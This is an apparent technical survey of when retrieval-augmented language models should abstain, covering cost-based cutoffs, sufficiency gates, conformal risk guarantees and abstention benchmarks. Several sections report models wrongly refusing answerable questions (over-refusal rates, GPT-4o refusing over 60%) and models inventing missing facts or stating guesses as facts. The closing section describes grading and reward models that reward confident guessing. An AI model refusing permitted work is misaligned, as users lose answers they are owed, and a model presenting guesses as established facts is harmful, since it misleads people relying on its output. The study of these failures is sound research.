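Many operators can't put a number on $c$. They can instead set the highest error rate they will accept and answer as many questions as possible within it, or fix the coverage they need and minimise errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that all these approaches lead to the same strategy, which is to answer a question when its estimated risk of error is below a cutoff and abstain when it is above.

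*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) recommends a target error rate among released answers equal to the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. That ratio is the right limit for each question, but it is too lenient as a limit on the average. With $c = 3$, an answer is worth releasing only if its risk of error is below 25%. Suppose the model faces 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on half of them and a 60% chance on the rest. Answering everything gives an average error rate of 22.5%, which meets the target, but it scores 10 points, while answering only the first half scores 40.

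*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied the cost rule to three commercial RAG products, with $c = 4$ and therefore a threshold of 80%. Google's product had the highest accuracy on 1,000 factual questions, at 96.8%, followed by OpenAI's at 94.8% and CustomGPT.ai's at 86.6%. With the penalty, OpenAI's scored highest, at 0.862 points per question, followed by Google's at 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's at 0.767. OpenAI's lead over Google's narrowly missed statistical significance.

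All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both measures. It abstained on 11.1% of questions, far more than the others, but when it answered it was right 97.5% of the time, about the same as the others. The scoring also applied the full penalty to any answer, even a true one, on 18 questions that the documents didn't cover. An operator who wants answers to be supported as well as true can penalize unsupported answers in the same way.

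### A worked example

In this invented example, a system receives 1,000 questions. For 700 of them the context is sufficient, and the model answers 90% of these correctly. For the other 300 the context is insufficient, and the model answers 40% correctly. A sufficiency judge classifies the context correctly 93% of the time in each group, which matches the best accuracy that Joren and colleagues reported. Its errors are independent of the model's. The system abstains whenever the judge classifies the context as insufficient.

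Without the gate, the model gets 630 + 120 = 750 answers right and 250 wrong. With the gate, the judge passes 651 of the 700 sufficient contexts and 21 of the 300 insufficient ones. The model gets about 586 of the first group and 8 of the second right, for a total of about 594 right answers and 78 wrong ones.

| | Answered | Right | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 3 | Score at c = 9 |
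|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75.0% | 500 | 0 | −1,500 |
| Gate, 93% judge | 672 | 594 | 78 | 88.4% | 517 | 361 | −105 |
| Gate, perfect judge | 700 | 630 | 70 | 90.0% | 560 | 420 | 0 |

The gate removes about 172 wrong answers and about 156 right ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than about 0.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is surely true for most serious uses, but it may not be for a pub quiz.

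About 112 of the 156 lost right answers come from contexts that the judge correctly marked insufficient, but where the model would have been right anyway. Even a perfect judge would lose 120 right answers to remove 180 wrong ones, which would be worthwhile only if $c$ were above two thirds. The cost rule gives the same figure, because 40% of those 300 answers are right and $c/(1+c)$ is 40% when $c$ is two thirds.

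At $c = 9$ the gated system scores below zero because its answers are right 88.4% of the time and the rule requires 90%. Its operator would do better to switch it off. Even with a perfect sufficiency judge, it would score zero. When errors are penalized this heavily, the system also has to identify answers that are likely to be wrong despite sufficient context, which the judge doesn't detect.

The break-even point of 0.9 depends heavily on the model's accuracy without sufficient context. It rises from about 0.76 to about 1.96 across the 35–62% accuracy range that Joren and colleagues found, so the better a model answers without the documents, the less useful the gate is.

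The break-even cost also depends on whether the judge's mistakes are independent of the model's. In the worst case, where the judge rejects sufficient contexts only when the model was right and passes insufficient ones only when it was wrong, the break-even cost would rise to about 1.06. In the best case, it would drop to about 0.43. The worst case is plausible, since a passage that looks complete but isn't could mislead both the judge and the model.

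All these figures count a correct answer at full value even if the documents don't support it. If only correct answers from sufficient contexts count, as they might for a lawyer, the gate loses 44 useful answers instead of 156 and is worthwhile once $c$ is above about 0.26.

### Adding the model's own confidence

The gate in the example treats all insufficient contexts alike, but the model's chance of being right varies a lot among them. Joren and colleagues looked at why models answer correctly without sufficient context. Sometimes the model learned the answer in training, or the passages supply all but one link and it learned that link in training. Sometimes it guesses correctly. One of their questions is whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, which a guess would get right half the time. At $c = 3$, it is worth releasing an answer the model learned well, but not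 a guess with even odds.

Their solution combines the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence in its answer:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability $P$ that it is right. For commercial models, a single prompt asks for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and the system keeps the likelier one. For open models, the system samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct, which is more expensive.
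2. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient ($S = 1$) or insufficient ($S = 0$).
3. A logistic regression, fitted on questions with known answers, combines the two signals into an estimate of the chance that the answer is right:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 P)}}.$$

4. The system releases the answer if $\hat{p}$ reaches a cutoff, and otherwise abstains. The operator can move the cutoff to get more coverage or more accuracy.

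The weights $\beta$ come from the data, so the regression can correct a model that regularly overstates its confidence. Since $S$ is either 0 or 1, the method sets two cutoffs on the model's confidence, normally a lower one for sufficient contexts and a higher one for insufficient ones. For example, the system might release an answer at 60% stated confidence if the context is sufficient, but require 90% if it isn't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, an earlier paper on classifying remote-sensing images, supports this design. It shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate cutoffs for different classes can do better.

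Joren and colleagues compared the combined gate with one that used confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the combined gate improved selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, at the strictest cutoffs, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at around 70% coverage. Both figures describe specific parts of the curves, not averages over them.

The sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue's multi-hop questions. Its fitted weight was zero, so the combined gate was identical to the confidence-only gate. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and Joren and colleagues suggest that its confidence already predicted most of the errors. A sufficiency label can't help much if the model usually fails even when the retrieved text contains the answer.

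### Why confidence is less reliable when there are documents

The combined gate depends on the model's confidence, which retrieved text can distort. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven measures of uncertainty on two older open 7-billion-parameter models. They computed each measure from ten sampled answers to the same question. Some measures use the probabilities the model gives its answers, and others use how much the answers differ. One of the latter, EigV, is roughly a count of distinct answers.

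On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the Mistral model's uncertainty, measured by EigV, averaged 4.18 with no documents and 1.08 with either a relevant document or a deliberately irrelevant one. For Llama 2, the other model, EigV fell from 4.25 with no documents to 2.28 with an irrelevant one and 1.17 with a relevant one. We can't tell from these averages whether a model given an irrelevant document was repeating the same wrong answer or the same refusal, but a gate that answers when uncertainty is low would go wrong in either case.

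Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions for a good uncertainty measure by comparing a model's answers with and without documents. Uncertainty should fall if the documents support the model's original answer or change it from wrong to right. It should rise if the documents contradict an answer that the model keeps, or change a right answer to a wrong one. For example, if a model correctly names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium but switches to Wembley after reading the documents, its uncertainty should rise. An irrelevant document that doesn't change the answer shouldn't change the uncertainty.

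No uncertainty measure met all five criteria. Uncertainty tended to fall whatever the documents contained, so the measures did well when it should fall but badly when it should rise. On PopQA with an ordinary search engine, the EigV measure rose in only 20.6% of cases where the documents changed Llama 2's answer from right to wrong.

Their partial repair multiplies the uncertainty by a correction factor based on whether the answers with and without documents agree and how well the documents support each. The best version measures support with MiniCheck and puts 90% of the weight on support for the answer given with documents, so it is close to adding an answer check to the confidence score. It raised EigV's AUROC for separating right and wrong answers from 0.62 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.70 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions.

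The correction depends on the documents being true. If a false passage supports a false answer, the correction lowers the uncertainty and makes the gate more likely to release the answer. Soudani and colleagues didn't test the self-rated probabilities that Joren and colleagues used, or any recent large model, so the size of the problem in current systems is uncertain. Operators can measure it by comparing their model's confidence with and without irrelevant passages.

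### Putting a limit on the error rate

The usual way to choose a cutoff score is to try several on questions with known answers and keep the best. Some of that cutoff's apparent success will be luck. Statistical methods can allow for this and set an upper limit on the true error rate. They work with any model and any score. If the score is a poor guide to correctness, the limit still holds, but the system answers few questions or none.

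Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible cutoff as a hypothesis to test. The operator chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the error rate and a tolerance $\delta$ for the chance that the procedure goes wrong. The procedure then picks a cutoff $\hat\lambda$ for which

$$\mathbb{P}\left(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability concerns which held-out questions are drawn. If the error limit and the allowed chance of exceeding it are both 10%, at least 90% of the question sets an operator might draw would lead to a cutoff with a true error rate of 10% or less, or to no cutoff at all.

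One version of the procedure tests cutoffs in order, starting with the strictest. For each cutoff, it calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate among answered questions were above 10%. If this probability (the p-value) is 10% or less, the cutoff passes and the procedure tests the next one. It stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the last cutoff that passed. In this invented example, the p-values come from the binomial distribution.

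| Cutoff | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 2.4% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 6.0% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 28% | Stop |

The operator should use 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 is also below 10%, but 17 errors or fewer in 200 answers would be quite common even if the true rate were 10%. The operator has to fix the order of the tests before anyone looks at the results. If even the strictest cutoff fails, the procedure returns no cutoff, and the operator can't claim to meet the 10% limit.

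Low error limits need a lot of labelled data. To certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, a system has to answer at least 22 held-out questions without a mistake. For a 5% limit it needs 45, and for 1% it needs 230. Any mistake raises these numbers. Questions on which the system abstains don't count towards them, so the test set has to be larger still.

*Conformal risk control* is a simpler method with a different guarantee. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, it keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$. It takes the most lenient setting whose average loss on the $n$ held-out examples is no more than

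$$\alpha - \frac{B-\alpha}{n},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. With $B = 1$, a limit of 10% and 1,000 examples, the average loss has to be 9.91% or lower.

The method only works if the loss never rises as the setting gets stricter. The share of *all* questions that the system answers wrongly never rises, because abstaining more can only remove wrong answers. The error rate among *answered* questions can rise, because a stricter cutoff might remove mostly right answers. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which uses conformal risk control on maths problems, separates the two rates. In the 1,000-question example, the gated system gives wrong answers to 7.8% of all questions, but 11.6% of the answers it releases are wrong. It would meet a 10% limit on the first rate but not on the second, which matters more to users who rely on the answers they receive.

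No method can meet a strict limit without abstaining fairly often. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result that if a model's error rate is $\mu$ and the limit is $\alpha$, the system has to abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of the questions. A model that is wrong 25% of the time must abstain on at least 21% of questions to meet a 5% limit, and it can only do that well if it abstains on nothing but wrong answers. Real gates are nowhere near this. The gate in the worked example abstained on 33% of questions to reach an 11.6% error rate, for which the theoretical minimum is about 15%.

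The guarantee also depends on how people or programs labelled the held-out answers. If the labels come from a lenient judge, the certified error rate will be too low. If the labels record only whether an answer was true, the guarantee doesn't cover whether the documents supported it.

Operators can set separate limits for different kinds of mistake. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes wrong answers to answerable questions from any answer to an unanswerable one. In tests on five small models without retrieval, a model's confidence in an answer was a fair guide to whether it was right, but a poor guide to whether the question was answerable. A second signal, read from the model's internal state, was a much better guide to answerability, although answerability could largely be predicted from the wording of the questions alone.

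Wagner required that a system answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of its wrong answers to answerable ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a gate that used both signals met these limits while releasing 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a gate that used confidence alone. The test set had only 16 correct answers, so these percentages represent 12 and 5 answers. The 50% limit is also very loose. Wagner couldn't certify a tighter one, partly because each certification set had only 18 to 22 wrong answers to answerable questions.

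Researchers have begun to apply conformal methods to RAG. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025) uses them on the context the model receives, and *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses them on sets of evidence.

### When the guarantee stops holding

These guarantees assume that the held-out questions and users' later questions come from the same distribution, which is often false in a working system. Suppose users in the worked example start asking about more recent events, and the share of questions with sufficient context drops from 70% to 40%. Even if the model and the judge are exactly as accurate as before on questions with and without sufficient context, the system now releases 414 answers per 1,000 questions, and about 62 of them are wrong. The error rate rises from 11.6% to 15.1%, so a certificate for 13% would no longer be valid.

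Operators can correct for this kind of shift if they know how the mix has changed. They weight each held-out question by how much more or less common its type has become, so here a question with insufficient context would count double and one with sufficient context would count about 0.57. The correction assumes that the chance of a right answer, given the question and its passages, has stayed the same.

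Changes in the documents can break that assumption. If a law changes and the index still contains the old text, the same question with the same passages now gets a wrong answer. Reweighting old examples won't reveal the error, so the operator needs new labels. Giving recent examples more weight helps with gradual change, but it reduces the effective sample size. If each example counts 1% less than the one after it, the collection is equivalent to about 200 equally weighted examples, however large it grows.

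The system can also change while the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that changing how the model runs after calibration breaks the same assumption. An operator who changes the model's settings should therefore recalibrate. The same applies after replacing the search engine or splitting documents differently, because either would change the passages the model sees.

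Even without any shift, the limit applies to the average over all questions, so errors can be concentrated in one group. In the worked example, 60% of the answers the gate releases from insufficient contexts are wrong, but these answers are so few that the overall error rate is still 11.6%. A medical service might likewise meet its limit while making many errors on rare diseases. Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups the operator can identify in advance, but each group needs its own few dozen or few hundred labelled questions.

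## Do models abstain when the needed evidence is missing?

A prompt can tell a model to answer only from the retrieved text and to decline otherwise. This requires no second model or threshold, but it depends on the model detecting when evidence is missing. In the tests below, abstention rates on questions that models should decline range from under 10% to over 90%, and some of the models that abstain most often also decline many questions they could have answered.

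### What the 2024 models did

Joren and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Gemma 27B to answer only from the search results. Retrieval produced more correct answers but fewer abstentions. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without documents to 52% with them, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that having any text makes a model more confident.

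I doubt this is the whole explanation, because these rates cover all questions, including the many that the documents made answerable. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, whose questions have answers that change over time, so a model without documents has good reason to decline. The retrieved pages were sufficient for 77.4% of those questions, so a model that abstained exactly when they were insufficient would have declined only 22.6%.

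The set that Joren and colleagues labelled by hand included about 50 questions with insufficient context. On these, models abstained 50–73% of the time, answered wrongly 15–40% of the time and answered correctly 8–23% of the time. GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong answers (15.4%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro the most (40.4%). On larger sets, where a model judged whether the context was sufficient, wrong answers tended to outnumber abstentions, especially on multi-hop questions.

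### Why models are often right without enough evidence

The earlier figure of 35–62% correct answers from insufficient context comes from the larger sets. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of these questions correctly on MuSiQue, 59.5% on HotpotQA and 44.1% on FreshQA. Gemma 27B, a much smaller model, got 10.1%, 37.9% and 6.9% right.

Answers learned in training can't be the whole explanation, because Joren and colleagues still found many correct answers after removing the questions that a model could answer without documents.

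In some cases the model fills a gap in the text. One question is which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their sitcom roles, so the role has to come from the model's training. Another is who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes that title as a video game and names Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, so the model only has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

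A model can also answer an ambiguous question correctly by luck. If a question asks for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, the model may happen to pick the cast member the question's author had in mind.

Some of the contexts judged insufficient may also have been sufficient. The judge rejected about 6% of the sufficient contexts in the hand-labelled set. If it did the same on MuSiQue, only about one in 20 of the MuSiQue contexts it rejected would have been sufficient, far too few to explain GPT-4o's 61.4%. However, Jain and Garimella's similar judge was only 59% accurate on a version of MuSiQue, so the true share could be much higher.

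A strict gate that blocked every question with insufficient context would also block these correct answers. The judge labelled 55.4% of the MuSiQue contexts insufficient. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-4o would correctly answer about 37 that have sufficient context and 34 that don't. The gate would lose those 34 of 71 correct answers and prevent at most 21 wrong ones. For Gemma 27B, it would lose only about 6 of 16 correct answers and might prevent as many as 50 wrong ones.

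### When all the evidence is gone

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions for *LIT-RAGBench* about invented companies, products and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question came with at least eight passages. To make the questions unanswerable, they removed every passage with relevant evidence and kept those that were only related, for example because they shared keywords with the question. They added six questions with contradictory or cut-off passages, for a total of 60 that a model should decline. They instructed models to answer from the passages and to say so if they couldn't.

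The table shows results for eight of the 15 models on the English version.

| Model | Correctly declined (of 60) | Wrongly declined (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 12 |
| GPT-5-nano | 49 | 1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 correctly declined two more questions than GPT-5 but wrongly declined 15 more. If GPT-5 answered those 15 correctly, Claude's extra abstentions would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did more than seven times as much harm as a correct answer did good. The two-question difference could easily be due to chance.

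Over-abstention depends on the language and layout of the evidence as well as on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly declined only 8 of the same 54 questions in the original Japanese. Several models also abstained when a long table was split across passages in a shuffled order, although all the data was there. Do Rosario and colleagues found that a third of the failures in pilot runs of CustomGPT.ai, a commercial product, were abstentions on questions whose answers were in the retrieved text.

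### When one fact is missing from a familiar subject

Retrieved text often covers the right subject but lacks a needed fact. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested how models handle such gaps using the video game *Minecraft*, whose developers keep adding items. The models could search a fan wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version answered 700 of the questions, while another 300 were unanswerable because they came from pages created later. The models could also draw on their training, but a check without documents found no sign that they had learned the newer facts.

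One question is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B correctly replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, without documents, made up a figure of 8. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor was not a recognized item, so it would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last kind of reply a *premise denial* and don't count it as an abstention, because an item missing from old documents may still exist. The same mistake would matter more if a user asked about a law passed last month.

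They tested 27 models in 40 configurations, running some models with step-by-step reasoning ("thinking") both on and off. The table shows a selection, with thinking off where it could be switched. In the "repeated search" condition, a model could request up to two more searches if it judged the passages insufficient.

| Model | Abstained: no documents | Abstained: one search | Abstained: repeated search | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
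|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 33.0% | 24.7% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 99.4% |
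| Mean of all 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% | – |

Retrieval made models abstain much more often, whereas Joren and colleagues found that it made them abstain less. The two results are compatible because the abstention rates in the table cover only questions that a model should decline, while Joren and colleagues' rates cover all questions. The abstention rates without retrieval also differ. Without documents, most models guessed about *Minecraft*, so their abstention rates could rise a lot. A retrieved list of horse armor that doesn't include copper probably also makes it easier for a model to detect that the evidence is missing.

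Even with one search, models failed to abstain on about 44% of the unanswerable questions. Premise denials made up 13.8% of all replies to those questions, and most of the other failures were unsupported answers. Gemma 4 31B gave the most encouraging results. It abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones.

### Noticing a flaw and naming it

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, started with 200 questions that leading models could answer and used language models to introduce a flaw into the question or its passages. The flaw could be an ambiguity, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false premise, a request for detail that the text doesn't give, or a request for an opinion. For example, one edit replaced "the East India Company" with "the company" in a question and added a sentence about the Dutch East India Company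 to the passage, so the question no longer had a single answer.

Each kind of damage came in three strengths. The weakest left the question answerable, so refusing to answer counted as too cautious. The resulting test set had 1,600 items with short contexts, based on Natural Questions, and 1,506 items with ten passages each. More than 30 models were tested, but only the leading ones did the ten-passage items. For each item, a model had to either answer or give a code for the flaw it had found.

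A refusal counted as accurate only if the code was right. On that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the short contexts, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% with ten passages. DeepSeek-R1 did best with ten passages, at 47.4%.

These scores understate how well the models abstain, because a gate depends only on whether the model refuses. When a question about a short context asked for more detail than the text gave, models refused about 94% of the time on average but gave the right code only 7.6% of the time. They usually reported missing information instead, which most users would accept as an explanation. The right code would be useful to a system that acts on it, for instance by searching again when a fact is missing but asking the user to clarify when a question is ambiguous.

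When the needed fact was missing, models still answered an average of 11.5% of the time with a short context and 56.9% of the time with ten passages. Flawed test items can't explain much of this gap, since a human checker rejected only about 13% of the missing-fact items in the ten-passage set. More likely, the other passages contain plausible substitutes for the missing fact. Most working RAG systems supply several passages, so the higher figure is more relevant.

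Models also refused too much. On questions with only minor damage, they wrongly refused 34.3% of the time with short contexts and 45.9% with ten passages. Some refused a financial question because "bank" has two meanings, although the context made the meaning clear. These questions contain deliberate distractions, so the rate on ordinary questions is probably lower. GPT-4o was an extreme case. With short contexts, it answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable questions but refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Across models, these two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so much of the difference between models is in how readily they refuse, not in how well they tell good contexts from bad ones.

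### Searching again

In Thakur and colleagues' test, searching again when the first search failed lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 56.4% to 46.4% and barely changed accuracy on answerable ones (68.5% to 69.3%). For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it found a passage on Magma Cubes and answered from that. Thakur and colleagues can't tell whether the extra text or the extra decisions caused the drop, but retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention.

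In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool that the models could use up to ten times. Half the questions are unanswerable even with search, because nobody knows the answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the premise is false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or the question is too vague ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The other half are answerable questions matched to these by length and topic.

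Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered average abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of the drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 percentage points. Search therefore did little harm to most of these models, but the extra computing brought them no gain on unanswerable questions.

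Whether models abstain depends heavily on what the search returns. When all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer to an unanswerable question, the six models in this part of the study abstained only 16–20% of the time. When all the documents suggested that the question had no answer, they abstained 89–99% of the time. Documents suggesting that there was no answer made up only 13–22% of the results, presumably because people rarely write about questions that nobody can answer. Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this type per question to the collection, but abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search ranked them too low.

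Earlier questions in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains, which tests with only one question per conversation don't measure. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a run of answerable questions, while its abstention rate stayed stable or rose slightly after a run of unanswerable ones.

### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, mostly without retrieval, on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same average rate. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing information, or gave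 a definite answer even though their written reasoning expressed doubt.

The evidence from tests with documents is more mixed. Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between abstention and either model size or release date, although larger models were more accurate on answerable questions. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem, but their figures show some improvement with size. Refusal accuracy roughly tripled between the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and rose from 5.1% to 19.3% between the smallest and largest OLMo 2 models. Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size. These gains may come partly from larger models choosing the right code more often.

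When Muhamed and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, its refusal accuracy rose by less than one point. In Thakur and colleagues' test, thinking significantly lowered abstention for 8 of 13 models when they had no documents, and raised it for none. With documents, thinking raised abstention from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 83.3% to 65.0% for Gemma 4 31B. An operator who turns thinking on should therefore measure abstention again.

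None of these tests covers the flagship models of late 2026. The newest models tested include Gemini 3 Flash, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are mostly small or inexpensive. The flagships may well be better at abstaining when evidence is missing, but abstention showed no link to release date, which is a reason not to assume so.

### How much the wording of the prompt matters

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested the effect of a single sentence. Each test case paired a three-part question with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the material covers only the first two. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered 30 such cases five times.

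When the prompt only introduced the reference material, Claude made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama about 90%. Mohammadi then added two sentences telling the models to answer only from the material and to say so when it didn't cover a part. Claude's rate fell to 0% and Llama's to 6%. Claude still answered every covered part, while Llama withheld an answer on 7% of them.

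This is a very good result for such a simple fix, but the material was short and one person wrote all the cases. Xie and colleagues got a smaller effect on their unanswerable questions. Telling six models that they could abstain raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples of good abstentions raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points on average with either prompt, although GPT-4o-mini lost about four points with the examples. A stricter prompt can lead models to reject more questions they could have answered. When Thakur and colleagues tried RefusalBench's instruction to use only the context, models declined many answerable *Minecraft* questions. Fine-tuning models to abstain involves a similar trade-off.

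In Mohammadi's test, models told to stay within the material still sometimes made it sound more definite than it was. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the score needed is 6.5". A reader would find this error hard to spot because the answer does come from the source, but without its qualification. An abstention rate doesn't measure this error, so catching it requires checking the finished answer.

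### Why the rates can't be compared

Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 91.7% of the questions it should have declined in the test by Itai and colleagues, 73.7% in the one by Thakur and colleagues, and 48.5% in the one by Xie and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.7% in the Itai test and 36.1% on RefusalBench's ten-passage items. The tests differ in why a question has no answer and in what they count as an abstention.

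| Test | Why the model should decline | How it scores a partial or hedged reply |
|---|---|---|
| Joren and colleagues | The answer exists, but the retrieved text lacks it | As an abstention only if it amounts to "I don't know" |
| Itai and colleagues | Evidence removed, mostly by deleting whole passages | Right or wrong, by comparison with a reference reply |
| Muhamed and colleagues | One of six kinds of damage, including ambiguity and false premises | The model must answer or give a code, and only the right code earns credit |
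| Thakur and colleagues | The fact is newer than the documents, so it is out of their scope | Not as an abstention if it includes a premise denial or a guess |
| Xie and colleagues | Nobody knows, the premise is false, or the question is too vague | As an abstention if it doesn't commit to an answer |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Any of six reasons, including outdated knowledge and matters of opinion | As an abstention, even if it answers part of the question |
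| Mohammadi | The material covers only some parts of the question | Part by part, and a hedge doesn't cancel a claim |

Tests differ in what they count as abstention. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that the answer usually depends on income, Kirichenko and colleagues would probably count the reply as an abstention, while Mohammadi would count it as an unsupported claim. Denying a question's premise can be correct in one test, where the model is asked how many eggs tigers lay, and an error in another, where it is asked about copper horse armor. Some tests also forbid the model to use what it learned in training, while others allow it.

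Results also depend on how researchers remove the evidence. The small models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* almost always declined when the answer was missing, while Chen and colleagues' models often answered from insufficient evidence. A test can also penalize correct answers if it relies on the kind of relevance labels that Kochergin and Konovalov found unreliable.

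Most of these studies use a language model to score the replies, and these judges vary in accuracy. The judge in AbstentionBench matched human labels 88% of the time, and Xie and colleagues' judge matched them 84% of the time. Thakur and colleagues' judge, which sorted replies into abstentions, denials and answers, matched the human majority on 96% of a small sample.

Changing the judge can change the result. Mohammadi found that, without the extra instruction, Claude handled 54% of the parts correctly and Llama 44% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same replies, the scores were 30% and 32%, essentially no difference. The stronger judge also found many more unsupported additions in the replies that followed the instruction, raising their share of the covered parts from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama.

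## Can a model be trained to abstain at the right time?

Ordinary training does little to encourage a model to abstain, so an instruction to abstain has to overcome the habits the model has learned. Developers can instead train a model to abstain, either with examples or with rewards. The resulting models range from ones that guess as much as before to ones that decline nearly every question.

### Why guessing pays

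*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes much of the problem to how developers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date still has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might rate it below an answer containing false statements. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn the point when the search finds nothing useful.

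Grading affects how models behave because developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's replies during training. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident, detailed replies whether or not they are accurate, it trains the language model to present guesses as facts.

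The wrong guesses start earlier, when the model first learns to predict text. Country capitals appear in that text many times, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, and no pattern would let the model work it out. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) add that including abstentions in the text would not solve the problem. Later training has to teach the model when to abstain, but accuracy scores discourage developers from doing this.

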